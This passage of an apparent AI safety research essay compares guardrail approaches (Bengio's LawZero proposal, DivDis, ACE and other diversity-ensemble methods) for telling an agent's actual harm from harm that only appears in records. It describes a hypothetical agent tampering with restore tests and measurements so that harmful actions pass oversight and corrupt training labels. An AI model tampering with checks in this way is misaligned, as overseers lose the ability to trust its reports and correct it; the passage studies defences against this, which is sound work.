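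The third participant is right that breadth alone is useless, but "as hard" is probably too strong, since narrowing a list to five takes less knowledge than narrowing it to one. It still takes some knowledge, and a prior that favours short descriptions won't supply it, because such a prior may favour recorded harm over actual harm. A developer who wants to add "the backups are really gone" to the list by hand has to connect those words to whatever the model uses to represent disks and files, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues posed.

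LawZero hopes to make that connection by having its system state its explanations in ordinary language. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepts that this isn't a complete solution. He argues that the system might fail to reveal something it knows, but that with enough data and computing power its confident answers would be true. Future harm is a matter of chance, so the guardrail would query whether its probability lies in a given range, such as 0.9 to 0.95, which has a definite answer under the posterior.

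This depends on the word "harm" keeping its meaning inside the system. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that meanings would drift, and suggested testing them against those of an ordinary language model. Such a test would catch a bizarre reading of "harm" but might well miss a drift towards "recorded harm", because "harm" and "recorded harm" give the same answer in almost every example anyone would think to test.

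### Training networks to disagree

A developer can also look for the missing hypotheses directly by training networks to fit the same labels in different ways. Lee and colleagues, citing D'Amour and colleagues (2020), call data "underspecified" when several plausible hypotheses fit them equally well, as with the bird photographs.

Their method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled examples of the new situation, here photographs with all four combinations of bird and background. A single network has two outputs, called heads. Training makes both heads fit the labels, and also makes their answers to the unlabelled photographs as close as possible to statistically independent. It does this by reducing their mutual information:

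I = Σ P(y₁, y₂) × log[P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁) × P(y₂))]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two heads' predictions, and the sum runs over all pairs of predictions. If each head predicts "waterbird" half the time, I is 0.69 when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they are independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that always predicts the opposite of the other still uses the same feature. An optional penalty stops a head from making the same prediction for every unlabelled photograph.

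The developer then asks a person to label a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that does better. On the hardest combination of bird and background, this raised accuracy to 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the ordinary ensemble. Four labels were enough to beat two other methods that used 128. On tumour images from a hospital not in the training data, DivDis was right 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods. On the hardest group of celebrity photographs, its accuracy was only 55.0 per cent, while another method reached 81.1 per cent when tuned with group labels.

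The company could apply DivDis to the agent's past proposals, most of which nobody has labelled. If those proposals include some key replacements, one head might learn the deletion function and the other the access function. But these functions are far from independent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals delete uncopied files and another 10 make data inaccessible in some other way. The deletion function flags the 30, and the access function flags all 40. Independent heads with those rates would both flag only about one proposal, so DivDis would push the heads away from the two functions the company needs.

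*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) points out that DivDis works best when the competing concepts are uncorrelated in the new data, and that a similar method, D-BAT, works best when they are opposed. ACE instead lets the developer set a minimum for how often any two concepts disagree. For the deletion and access functions, the right minimum would be 1 per cent. The company would have to guess that figure, but a low guess is safer than assuming independence.

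Other recent methods use disagreement between heads as a warning instead of choosing one head. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) gives each head a different bias on unlabelled data and treats inputs on which the heads disagree as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates its own unfamiliar examples from satellite and aerial images. It blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3, then trains the heads to be right about the clean images and to differ on the blurred ones. This avoids collecting unfamiliar inputs, but the heads learn to differ only in ways that blurring brings out, and no simple distortion would turn a file deletion into a key replacement.

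It isn't clear how well these methods work on harder problems. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found a simple way to stop networks from relying on the easiest feature in a small image test, but the method didn't work on more complex networks and tasks. When training concentrated on difficult examples, the networks either reached the same solutions as a random ensemble or learned misleading patterns. In language models, however, ensembles of small models did better than larger single models on out-of-distribution inputs, without needing a method to make the small models differ.

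*The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* reports that encouraging diversity during training almost always makes an ensemble worse. The bird experiment seems to contradict this, probably because the two concern different kinds of input. When the labels already determine the answer, making two networks disagree pushes at least one towards a mistake. DivDis encourages differences only on unlabelled inputs, and it helps when the labels don't determine the answers for those inputs. Encouraging diversity on familiar actions will therefore probably help little, and may make the ensemble worse.

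Training for disagreement also has trouble distinguishing actual harm from recorded harm. The unlabelled proposals have to include some tampering, or the two never differ. If the tampering succeeds, the person who chooses between the heads will see a passed restore test, label the action harmless and keep the wrong head. The company would do better to keep both heads and investigate whenever they disagree. If successful tampering has already put false labels in the training data, a head that has learned actual harm won't fit those labels, so training will push it towards recorded harm.

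### Finding hypotheses and weighting them

These methods produce an ensemble, but the reasoning behind them is close to Bayesian. Lee and colleagues argue that when the data can't separate several functions, our beliefs should cover as many of them as possible. However, the heads don't have sensible weights. If one head has learned the deletion function and the other the access function, their plain average for the key replacement is 0.50 because each function has one head. With 20 heads, the average would depend on how many the training objective happened to push towards each function.

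A mixture of the two approaches therefore looks better than either alone. The developer would train networks to disagree to find the hypotheses, then weight each hypothesis by its prior and its fit to the labels. With prior weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate for the key is again 0.30. Most of the gain comes from the search, because weighting can't help if the access function is missing. Weighting can also undo the gain if the prior penalises the access function heavily. When the possible harm is severe, it may be safer to ask a person whenever any head that fits the labels well predicts serious harm, though this would cause more false alarms.

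A developer could test the mixture directly on the datasets that Roger and colleagues built. They could train several heads on the programs with honest measurements, make the heads disagree on the harder programs, and then combine their answers by taking a plain average, a weighted average or the most pessimistic answer. Comparing the results with those of an ordinary ensemble that used the same amount of computing would show whether the disagreement had helped.
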